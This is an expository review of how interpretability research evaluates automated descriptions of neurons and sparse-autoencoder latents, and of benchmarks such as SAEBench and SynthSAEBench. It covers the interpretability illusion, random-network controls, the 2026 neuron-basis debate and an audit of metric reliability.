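A description also depends on which texts the researchers searched. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) had shown this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, two years before OpenAI's project. They looked at the sentences that most strongly activated "neuron 221" of the language model BERT. Among questions from the website Quora, these were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they began with a date, such as "On 15 September 1940". In novels, they were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher who searched only one collection would have been confident in a description that failed on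 the others.

The researchers checked how common this was using 624,712 sentences from four collections. Two annotators looked for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences had been chosen for strong activation or at random. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets for neurons and in 4 of the 29 random sets. Neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

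Bolukbasi and colleagues also tried random directions, which are weighted sums of all the neurons, and both annotators found a pattern in 27 of 33 sets. In AlexNet, by contrast, a random rotation removed 80% of the concept detectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for the BERT result. BERT places similar sentences close together, and each collection of sentences occupies its own region of the space. The sentences furthest out in any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours that resemble each other, whether or not the direction represents anything in the model.

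Their "neurons" were the 768 numbers in BERT's final summary of a sentence. OpenAI studied the hidden units of MLP layers, the parts of a language model that process each token separately, and the illusion may be weaker there. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that using a mixed corpus gives some protection, as does choosing neurons that predict one particular next word. But according to the paper, the illusion could return if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text.

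### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation took too much compute to use on sparse autoencoders, which can have millions of latents. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) replaced it with yes-or-no questions. They reasoned that because a latent is inactive on almost all text, a good description should mainly let a reader tell when the latent is active at all.

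In detection, a language model receives a description and several short passages, and predicts which passages activate the latent. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model classifies whether the marked tokens fit the description. For the description "names of cities", a detection task would be to predict whether "Paris was quiet in August" activates the latent. A fuzzing task would use the same sentence with either "Paris" or "quiet" marked. Half of the passages activate the latent, so guessing gives a score of about 0.5.

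Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 latents on 100 passages each:

| Score | With Llama 70B | With Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, one token at a time | $18,700 | $219,100 |

The cheaper kind of simulation needs probabilities that the providers of the best commercial models do not reveal. Fuzzing and detection cost less than simulation, and their scores matched human opinion about as well or better. When people rated 81 descriptions, their ratings correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection.

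For latents from Google's Gemma 2 9B, the median score was 0.76 for fuzzing and 0.74 for detection, compared with 0.51 for random descriptions. The same description could score well on one test and badly on another. "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters" scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation, because fuzzing only required the model to recognize a marked link as a link, while simulation required it to predict which part of the link activated the latent. Another description identified the right verbs but was vague about where they occurred, and it scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection.

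Descriptions also scored better on average when the describing model was given examples from across a latent's whole range of activations, rather than only the strongest. For one latent, the model described buffers, things that separate or protect, when given only the strongest activations. It added "buff" and the television character Buffy when given the whole range, and the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93. For a latent about food, however, the wider range led to a vague description about prepositions and articles, and the score was 0.54 instead of 0.89.

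Descriptions that are too broad can still score well, because most latents are active on less than 0.1% of text, so a random passage that does not activate one is usually about something completely different. Paulo and colleagues suggested using near misses, such as passages that activate a similar latent. Both tests also measure only how well a description matches the text that activates a latent, not the latent's effects. One Gemma latent makes the model write words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6. Latents with low fuzzing scores tended slightly to have effects that were easier to describe.

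Other researchers soon adopted the tests. *Group-SAE* (2024) uses both to compare ways of training sparse autoencoders. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports median scores of 0.75 and 0.76 and concludes that most of its descriptions are faithful. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes a similar test in SAEBench, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders.

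Simulation has since become a training target too. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe a whole vector of activations and another to rebuild the vector from the description, rewarding both for accurate reconstruction. This risks the problem described by Goodhart's law, because the two models could converge on wording that carries the information but isn't true in its ordinary sense. The researchers acknowledge that nothing in the training directly rewards faithfulness, but they found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they checked some of them with independent methods.

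### Good scores for random networks

The randomization test for saliency maps can be adapted to these scores by describing and scoring the latents of a network with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

They trained sparse autoencoders on each model and on three versions with random weights. One was the model before any training. For another, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones. For the third, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that stand for each token at the input. In a separate control, each token got a new random vector every time it appeared. They then used Llama 3.1 70B to describe 100 latents from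 each autoencoder and to take the fuzzing test.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. But in the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones. This agrees with Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that automated scores could be used to distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one.

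The control suggests why random networks do so well. Random weights scramble a token's vector, but they do so in the same way every time, so a sparse autoencoder can still find a latent that activates only on, say, "Tuesday". That latent has a short, accurate description. To see how common such latents were, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each one spread its activation over different tokens, using the entropy

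$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

where $p_t$ is token $t$'s share of the latent's total activation. (The base of the logarithm only sets the unit.) A latent that activates on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that activates equally on four tokens has an entropy of 2. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models it was usually lower and did not rise.

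The descriptions of random networks may well be true, but a high average score doesn't show that the latents reflect what a network has learned. Heap and colleagues claim no more than this, and they say that sparse autoencoders may still capture more from trained models than from random ones. An earlier control by Paulo and colleagues could not have revealed the problem, because they randomized the sparse autoencoder and left the language model intact. Its latents scored only 0.55 on fuzzing. Researchers can therefore use the score to detect a useless autoencoder, but it may not reveal that the language model had learned nothing for the autoencoder to find.

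*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) lists this result with other false positives, from attribution methods and probes. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparently significant brain activity because they had not corrected for running many statistical tests. Méloux and colleagues want interpretability researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives and to report how uncertain it is.

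### From neurons to latents and back

OpenAI had hoped that better methods of description would raise neurons' scores, but many researchers concluded that neurons were the wrong thing to describe. The leading theory was superposition, which holds that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. On this theory, each neuron takes part in many unrelated features, and a sparse autoencoder is needed to separate them. According to *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), the field moved away from neurons partly because automated descriptions fit them poorly and changed with the dataset.

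*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* then used the same simulation scores to argue that latents were easier to interpret than neurons and other baselines, which helped make the case for replacing neurons with latents. Paulo and colleagues also found that neurons scored well below latents, even when they counted only the most active neurons at each token.

The case for neurons reopened in 2026. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reported that circuits made of MLP neurons could be as sparse as circuits made of latents. In October came a long essay by Nick Cammarata, who had started OpenAI's neuron project and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls that OpenAI's most generous measure had counted about 1.7% of neurons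 as interpretable. The essay estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. (A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative.)

Goodfire's technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed on 10 November. In it, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router sends each token to a few of them. At each token, the researchers removed the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts. This raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, by only 2.9%. They argue that most of a neuron's contribution to the model comes when it activates strongly.

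The researchers then had AI agents run experiments on individual neurons and write descriptions, which they tested in several ways. In one test, a judge model used the description to predict whether a neuron would activate on a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the comparison passages were random text. That accuracy is impressive, but random text is an easy comparison. Suppose a neuron activates on 1% of passages, and the judge is right 95% of the time both on those passages and on the rest. In 10,000 passages, it would correctly flag 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron and wrongly flag 495 of the other 9,900. Only about one in six flagged passages would actually activate the neuron.

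The simulation test was more demanding than OpenAI's. Tigges and colleagues ablated a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, then substituted activations that a judge model had simulated from the description. This reversed 73% of the damage that could be reversed. Unlike a correlation, this measure gives more weight to the activations that matter to the model. But the test covers only strong activations, so it does not show that the descriptions hold across a neuron's whole range. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that a description is right about some of what activates a neuron, but not that it covers everything.

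Two weeks later, Shone and Dunlap published two posts from the Anthropic Fellows Program. They studied what a neuron does to the model's output as well as what activates it. An MLP neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the model's running state, and one can read that vector as a set of words the neuron makes more likely. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning in most layers, and that the neurons involved in recalling a fact generally represent concepts related to it.

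*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than searching for keywords or similar passages, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They were about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour. These results don't depend on any description score, so they suggest that neurons are useful even if the 90% figure is wrong.

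The debate has attracted attention outside research. The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during talks about buying or working with Goodfire. At Anthropic, however, the main interpretability team has been moving away from trying to break networks into parts. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now gives more weight to work that could help with safety within about 18 months.

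### What changed between 2023 and 2026

The models, the description methods and the standard of success all changed between the 1.7% and 90% results, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

Cammarata gives some credit to the models. The strongest evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret. When Cammarata retrained it with later improvements in architecture but the same size and data, 99% to 100% of them were. This comparison is well controlled, although it concerns one layer of a vision model. It is also hard to reconcile with the experiments of Zimmermann and colleagues, in which people found GoogLeNet at least as easy to understand as eight other vision models, most of them newer. The two results may not directly conflict, because Zimmermann and colleagues sampled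 units from the whole network and asked people to match photographs.

There is evidence that recently trained neurons in language models can still score badly on an older test. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares a new kind of network, which activates only a few neurons at a time, with ordinary dense networks. GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, described 100 neurons from each network and then sorted 20 passages per neuron by whether the neuron was active on them. Neurons in the smallest dense network scored 0.565, where chance is 0.5. A dense network with as many neurons as the sparse one scored 0.667, compared with 0.866 for the sparse network. The dense networks were experimental baselines, not large commercial models. Scale might therefore explain part of the difference from Goodfire's results, but a later training date was not enough to make these neurons easy to describe.

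The describing agents have improved. In 2023, GPT-4 wrote a sentence or two from five excerpts. Goodfire's agents can form a hypothesis, test it on new text and revise it, which is much closer to what OpenAI had found to raise scores. A more capable model alone might not have been enough. Using the same prompt, Paulo and colleagues got only slightly better descriptions from Claude 3.5 Sonnet than from Llama 3.1 70B, and both models' descriptions were about as good as a person's. Running the new agents on GPT-2 XL and the old procedure on Qwen could separate the effect of the agents from that of the models being described.

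One of Shone and Dunlap's examples clearly shows the change in the definition of success. A neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for John, the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by what activates it, but its output has a single effect, which is to make the word "John" more likely. Its automated description did not mention that word. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists five criteria researchers use to say that a unit has one meaning, and points out that a unit can meet one criterion and fail another.

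Goodfire's standard is also more lenient than the old one in some respects. It counts poles separately, so a neuron with one job when positive and another when negative counts as two clean poles. "One main job" allows for minor related jobs, and the emphasis on strong activations leaves out many of the cases that Huang and colleagues counted as errors. Cammarata acknowledges this, saying that the percentage depends on where one sets the thresholds and what one counts as "one thing". The new standard is well motivated, since weak activations seem to have little effect on the model, but an unknown part of the rise from 1.7% to 90% comes from its greater leniency.

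Critics have mostly questioned the breadth of the evidence. The sparsity figures in Goodfire's paper come from one model, and the researchers left its "shared expert", which processes every token, untouched. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) calculated that including the shared expert raises the share of active neurons the model keeps under Goodfire's rule from 7.8% to about 18%. The post also reports how many neurons 23 open models need at each token to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9%. Within each family of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every neuron had a perfect description, nobody could read 286,000 descriptions to understand why the model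 chose one word.

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) raises again the point that Bolukbasi and colleagues made about BERT. testingthewaters asks which texts Goodfire used, because people want interpretability most for situations that nobody anticipated, and proposes testing the descriptions on gibberish, on prompts designed to break a model's safety training, and on new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. Separately, inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to check the 90% figure.

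## Sparse autoencoder metrics, from loss recovered to SAEBench

Description scores are assigned to one latent at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can have thousands of easily described latents and still leave out much of what the language model computes. SAE designers have therefore relied mainly on two metrics that don't require descriptions: how many latents are active at once, and how much worse the language model performs when the SAE's output replaces the model's original activations.

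### The equations

An SAE's encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a list of latent activations $h$, and its decoder turns that list into an approximation of the original vector, $\hat{x}$:

$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of $W_D$ is one latent's direction, so the decoder multiplies each active latent's direction by its activation and adds up the results. In the original design, training minimizes

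$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|h\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latent activations, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses. Without this penalty, the SAE could use thousands of latents for every token, and they would be no easier to interpret than the original activations.

L0 is the average number of active latents per token. If three tokens activate 40, 60 and 80 latents, L0 is 60. Because a count changes in jumps, it is hard to minimize by gradual adjustments, so the original SAE design penalizes the sum of the activations instead. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) points out that this penalty also pushes every activation towards zero, including those the SAE needs.

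### Loss recovered

Even a small reconstruction error might remove something that the language model needs. To check, researchers run the model with $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$ and measure its loss at predicting the next token. They usually report the result as loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the original model's loss, $H^*$ is its loss with the reconstruction, and $H_0$ is its loss when researchers replace the activation with zeros. Suppose these are 3.0, 3.3 and 10.0. Then loss recovered is

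$$\frac{3.3-10.0}{3.0-10.0} = \frac{6.7}{7.0} \approx 96\%$$

This score can make the SAE seem to capture nearly everything because the comparison is with a broken model. A loss of 10.0 means giving the correct token a probability of about 1 in 22,000, not much better than guessing. On the same scale, a much smaller model with a loss of 3.7 would score 90%, even if it lacked most of the original model's abilities.

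Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. They reported in a footnote that it recovered 98.2% of the loss. In the main text, they reported that GPT-4 with the SAE inserted predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* (2024) listed this drop in performance among the method's limitations and said that fully mapping a leading model's concepts might require billions or trillions of latents.

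The two figures differ so much because a model's loss falls slowly as its developers spend more compute. Suppose that loss is proportional to $C^{-0.05}$, where $C$ is the training compute. In the worked case, the SAE multiplies the loss by 1.1, which is equivalent to multiplying the compute by

$$1.1^{-1/0.05} = 1.1^{-20} \approx 0.15$$

Under this assumption, an SAE that recovers 96% of the loss wipes out the benefit of 85% of the training compute.

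*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, argued in 2024 that loss recovered was misleading people outside the field. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, but a linear scale shows them as equal. An SAE that captured only half of a model's features, or even a tenth, might raise the loss by a small fraction of a unit. Bushnaq guessed that most SAEs reduced a model to the equivalent of 1% to 10% of its original compute, or less, but said that most papers' figures were hard to convert into compute. These figures are for one SAE at one layer, and studying circuits made of latents requires inserting several, which may do more damage.

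Lost compute is harder to calculate, however, because it requires a series of smaller models or a reliable curve relating loss to compute. Conmy, one of the developers of the Gated SAE, called it a useful but demanding alternative, and said that his team kept the comparison with zeros mainly for continuity with Anthropic's earlier work. Either measure works equally well for choosing between two SAEs at the same layer of the same model, because both rank them by the same loss. But loss recovered is misleading about how much of the model is still missing. Researchers still cite the GPT-4 figure to show how much is missing, as in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025).

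### The sparsity-fidelity frontier

An SAE can reconstruct activations more accurately if it uses more latents at once (a higher L0), so neither L0 nor loss recovered means much alone. Researchers train several SAEs of the same design with different values of L0 and plot reconstruction quality against L0 to get a curve called the sparsity-fidelity frontier. A new design beats an old one if it reconstructs better at the same L0.

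This comparison became the main evidence for new designs in 2024. Three of them changed how an SAE decides which latents are active:

| Design | Change from the original |
|---|---|
| Gated (April 2024) | Uses separate calculations for whether a latent is active and how strongly |
| TopK (June 2024) | Keeps only the $k$ largest latent activations, with no penalty on their sum |
| JumpReLU (July 2024) | Gives each latent its own threshold and sets anything below it to zero |

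Gao and colleagues' TopK SAE lets researchers set L0 directly instead of searching for the right $\lambda$. In their tests, it had a better frontier than the original design and was about level with Gated SAEs. They also reduced the number of dead latents, which never activate. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of an SAE's latents died during training, compared with 7% in their SAE for GPT-4.

Developers also began to release whole collections of trained SAEs. OpenAI published a set for GPT-2 small. In August 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, which has JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of its Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, some with about a million latents. Researchers without the budget to train large SAEs could now study the same ones, and several later benchmarks used Gemma Scope as their standard test object. (DeepMind's own team gave SAE research a lower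 priority in 2025, after poor results on practical tasks.)

Gao and colleagues did not regard a better frontier between reconstruction and sparsity as the goal. They noted that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent per token by having a separate latent for every possible activation vector, but it would reveal no structure in the model. They proposed further measures, including how well single latents predicted the labels in 61 classification tasks. Less sparse SAEs, those with a higher L0, had better classification results, but their latents were harder to explain with simple text patterns.

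Simple clustering suggests the same problem as the infinite SAE, though it is a much less extreme case. *StefanHex's Shortform* reported that clustering accounted for about as much of the variation in activations as ordinary SAEs with 4,000 or 16,000 latents. The clusters also looked interpretable at a glance, though StefanHex had not examined them closely.

### Feature absorption

An SAE can also improve its position on the frontier by making its latents less reliable. Suppose it has one latent for mammals and another for pigs. Both are active on the word "pig", because every pig is a mammal. If the SAE adds the mammal direction to the pig latent and turns off the mammal latent for pigs, it can reconstruct the input exactly as well with one fewer active latent.

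If 20 of 100 mentions of mammals are about pigs, the SAE originally needs 120 activations to represent these two features, and 100 after the change. The average number of active latents per mention falls from 1.2 to 1.0 with no loss of accuracy, so the frontier improves. But a researcher who uses the mammal latent to detect mammals will now miss every pig.

Chanin and others named this fault feature absorption in 2024. A latent that seems to mean "starts with S" may activate on 95% of such words and miss an arbitrary 5%, for which more specific latents encode the first letter instead. Someone who looks only at the latent's strongest activations would not notice the missed words.

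Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, measure absorption with a probe that recognizes a word's first letter. The probe gives a direction $p$ in the model's activations. A latent with activation $a_i$ and direction $d_i$ contributes $a_i d_i\cdot p$ to the letter feature. For words where the main latents fall short, the absorption score is

$$\frac{\sum_{i\in\text{absorbing}} a_i d_i\cdot p}{\sum_{i\in\text{absorbing}} a_i d_i\cdot p + \sum_{i\in\text{main}} a_i d_i\cdot p}$$

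If the main "starts with S" latents contribute 1 and the absorbing latents contribute 3, the score is 3/4. The benchmark averages this over many words and subtracts the result from 1, so that higher is better.

### SAEBench's eight metrics

Absorption is one of eight metrics in SAEBench, which Karvonen and colleagues released in December 2024 and described in a paper in March 2025. They complained that most work on SAEs measured progress by the frontier, while results on interpretability were often secondary or inconclusive. When they announced the benchmark, they wrote that the main difficulty was not knowing how to measure an SAE's quality. They tested many properties and did not combine the results into one score, because any weighting would be arbitrary.

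| Metric | Test |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Insert the reconstruction and measure the model's loss, alongside L0 |
| Automated interpretability | Have a language model describe latents and predict which passages activate them |
| Sparse probing | Train a probe for a labelled concept on only a few latents |
| Feature absorption | Measure how much of a first-letter feature the main latents miss |
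| Unlearning | Suppress latents linked to hazardous biology and check that other knowledge survives |
| RAVEL | Change one fact about a city or person while leaving others alone |
| Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) | Remove an unwanted concept from a biased classifier |
| Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) | Disable a classifier for one concept without affecting the others |

RAVEL, SCR and TPP test disentanglement, meaning whether separate concepts have separate latents. RAVEL adapts a 2024 benchmark by Huang and others. To change the country where a model places Paris, researchers encode "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE and copy selected latent values from Tokyo to Paris. After a successful edit, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the city's language. The Cause score measures how often the intended fact changes, the Isolation score measures how often the other facts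 stay the same, and the final score is their average. One Gemma Scope SAE scored 0.676 on Cause and 0.736 on Isolation, for a final score of 0.706.

For SCR, researchers train a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it learns gender as well as profession. They then set the $n$ latents most closely associated with gender to zero and test the classifier on a balanced set. If $A_{\text{base}}$ is its accuracy before the change, $A_{\text{abl}}$ its accuracy afterwards, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ the accuracy of a classifier trained without the bias, the score is

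$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}}-A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}}-A_{\text{base}}}$$

If accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.75 and the unbiased classifier reaches 0.95, for example, the SCR score is 0.15/0.35, or about 0.43. If gender is spread over hundreds of latents, removing 20 of them will not help much. If those latents also carry information about profession, removing them may even lower accuracy.

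TPP uses several professions at once, with one probe for each. Let $D_{ij}$ be the drop in accuracy of the probe for profession $j$ when researchers remove the latents most relevant to profession $i$. Then

$$\text{TPP} = \text{mean}_{i=j}\,D_{ij} - \text{mean}_{i\ne j}\,D_{ij}$$

If removing each profession's latents lowers its own probe's accuracy by 0.25 on average and the other probes' accuracy by 0.02, the score is 0.23. Both SCR and TPP build on a technique by Marks and others in which a person chose the latents to remove, but SAEBench chooses them automatically. Karvonen and colleagues used 20 latents for their main results, a number they thought a person could still inspect.

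### Matryoshka SAEs and the frontier

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs: the original ReLU, Gated, TopK, JumpReLU, P-annealing (which changes the sparsity penalty), BatchTopK and Matryoshka. BatchTopK applies the limit on active latents to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more than others. The SAEs had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and came from the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M.

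A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, has to reconstruct activations several times, using first a small group of its latents, then a larger group that includes the small one, and finally all of them. If $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, the error it minimizes is

$$\sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}} \|x-\hat{x}_m\|_2^2$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of group sizes. This encourages the SAE to put general concepts in the smallest group. A mammal latent there has a reason to activate on pigs, because the small group may have no pig latent to do the job.

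At L0 values below 100, BatchTopK had the best frontier on Gemma 2 2B, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-annealing and ReLU. Although Matryoshka ranked fifth on the frontier, it came first on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP in the usual L0 range of 40 to 200. Its advantage grew with the number of latents. For most other designs, adding latents improved loss recovered and description scores but worsened absorption and SCR. Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs, with up to a million latents, followed the same pattern.

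Matryoshka often lost its lead above an L0 of 200, and it had no SCR advantage on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suspected that this small model represented concepts such as professions too weakly for the test to work. ReLU was worst on the frontier, but it was about as good as the other designs at unlearning and had the best single-latent probing scores at high L0.

Karvonen and colleagues also applied part of the benchmark to SAEs trained on a random network, as Heap and colleagues had done with description scores. SAEs for the trained Pythia-1B did much better than those for its untrained version on sparse probing and SCR, but the untrained version scored higher on TPP. They warned against reading this as a fault in the metric, because TPP measures changes in probe accuracy and the probes on the untrained model started out less accurate.

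### SynthSAEBench and known features

None of the eight metrics compares latents with a language model's true features, since nobody knows what those are. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, replaced the language model with a program that generates artificial activations from known features. Each activation vector is

$$a = \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i d_i + b$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $c_i$ is its strength (zero if it is absent) and $b$ is a constant. The standard version, released in February 2026, has 16,384 features in only 768 dimensions, so their directions overlap. About 34 are present at a time. Some features are far more common than others, and some tend to occur together. The program arranges 10,880 of them in trees, where a specific feature can be present only if a more general one is, as with "golden retriever" and "dog".

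Researchers train SAEs on these activations without revealing the features, then compare the latents with the right answers in two ways. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each latent with a different feature and averages how closely their directions match. F1 measures whether a latent activates at the right times. It combines precision, the share of a latent's activations that are correct, with recall, the share of the feature's occurrences that the latent catches:

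$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If a latent activates 100 times, 80 of them correctly, and the feature occurs 160 times, precision is 0.80, recall is 0.50 and F1 is about 0.62.

Matryoshka again had the best latents of the five standard designs, with an F1 of up to about 0.88, despite poor reconstruction. Probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974, so the information was available in the activations and the SAEs had failed to separate it. The benchmark recommends SAEs with only 4,096 latents, on the grounds that real SAEs also have fewer latents than the model has features. This shortage encourages an SAE to mix features together, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider part of the problem to solve.

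The most direct evidence against the frontier came from Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. They reconstructed activations best but scored poorly on MCC and F1. When the researchers put the same features into fewer dimensions, so that the directions overlapped more, these SAEs reconstructed even better, but their latents matched the true features less well. On real language models, researchers could only suspect that an SAE was improving its reconstruction this way.

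The benchmark assumes that every feature is a single direction and that activations are sums of these directions, but some concepts in language models may have more complicated shapes. Its settings are also partly guesses, because no one knows how many features a real model has, how much they overlap or how they depend on one another. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call it a lower-bound test because a design that fails when its own assumptions hold is unlikely to work on a real model. Passing the test is much weaker evidence of how a design will perform on one.

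Known answers also make the score easy to optimize. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, Chanin describes having Claude work on the benchmark overnight. Claude raised F1 from 0.88 to 0.95, and within another day, with occasional human advice, matched the probes' 0.97. One of its improvements adapted an algorithm from a 2010 paper that Chanin had never heard of. Bussmann replied that a group of Claude agents had already reached 0.989 by adding a step that switches off latents that contribute little to the reconstruction. Chanin suspected that many of the high scores came from over-optimizing for this one artificial model, and planned to test the new designs on versions of it with different properties.

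### The 2026 audit

Chanin (2026) then audited SAEBench, which he had helped to build, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, published in May. The audit covered sparse probing, automated interpretability, RAVEL, SCR, TPP and a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. He tested whether the scores were repeatable, could distinguish one SAE from another, and agreed with known features.

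To check repeatability, Chanin ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed, so all the variation in scores was noise. If the five scores have a standard deviation of $s$, the scores of two SAEs tested once each must differ by about $3.93s$ for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. The multiplier is large partly because five runs give only a rough estimate of the noise.

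| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, 113 datasets, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Probing, 5 datasets, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Probing, 5 datasets, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, final score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, Cause only | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
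| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 latents removed | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

With 50 latents removed, two TPP scores would have to differ by almost as much as the average score for the difference to be distinguishable from variation between runs. RAVEL's final score varies very little between runs, but its Cause and Isolation scores each vary by almost 0.02. These two scores must therefore move in opposite directions, so a run that changes more of the intended facts also disturbs more of the others.

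For the second check, Chanin tracked scores during training, when an SAE should improve. He trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each. For all four, TPP fell over training with 50 or more latents removed but rose with ten removed, so a researcher could reverse the result by changing one setting. SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs even with ten latents removed. Reconstruction, probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL's final score improved steadily.

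These four SAEs were deliberately very different, but designers more often compare similar ones. Chanin therefore also trained four Matryoshka variants that differed only in the number of group sizes used at each training step. He trained each from three random starting points and calculated 34 scores, counting the same metric at different settings separately. The choice of variant accounted for more than 20% of the variation in only seven scores, a level that pure noise would reach less than once in a thousand times. Four of the seven were basic measures, three of reconstruction and one of the share of latents still in use. The other three were the 113-dataset probing score with one latent, the same score with five latents, and RAVEL's final score.

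On nine of the 34 scores, a different variant ranked first for each starting point, though Chanin notes that random rankings would produce this result 38% of the time. The four variants may also have been about equally good in every respect except reconstruction, in which case the other metrics should not have separated them. Still, the audit shows that a researcher who tests each variant once can easily mistake luck for progress. The metrics' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 for the very different SAEs and only 0.08 for the similar ones.

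A precise score can still measure the wrong thing. Chanin therefore rebuilt sparse probing, SCR and TPP for SynthSAEBench and compared their rankings of 35 trained SAEs with the rankings by MCC. (The other two metrics need real text or a real language model.) The correlations were:

| Score | Correlation with MCC |
|---|---|
| Probing for single features, 16 latents | 0.49 |
| Probing for combinations of features, 16 latents | 0.87 |
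| TPP, 10 latents removed | −0.03 |
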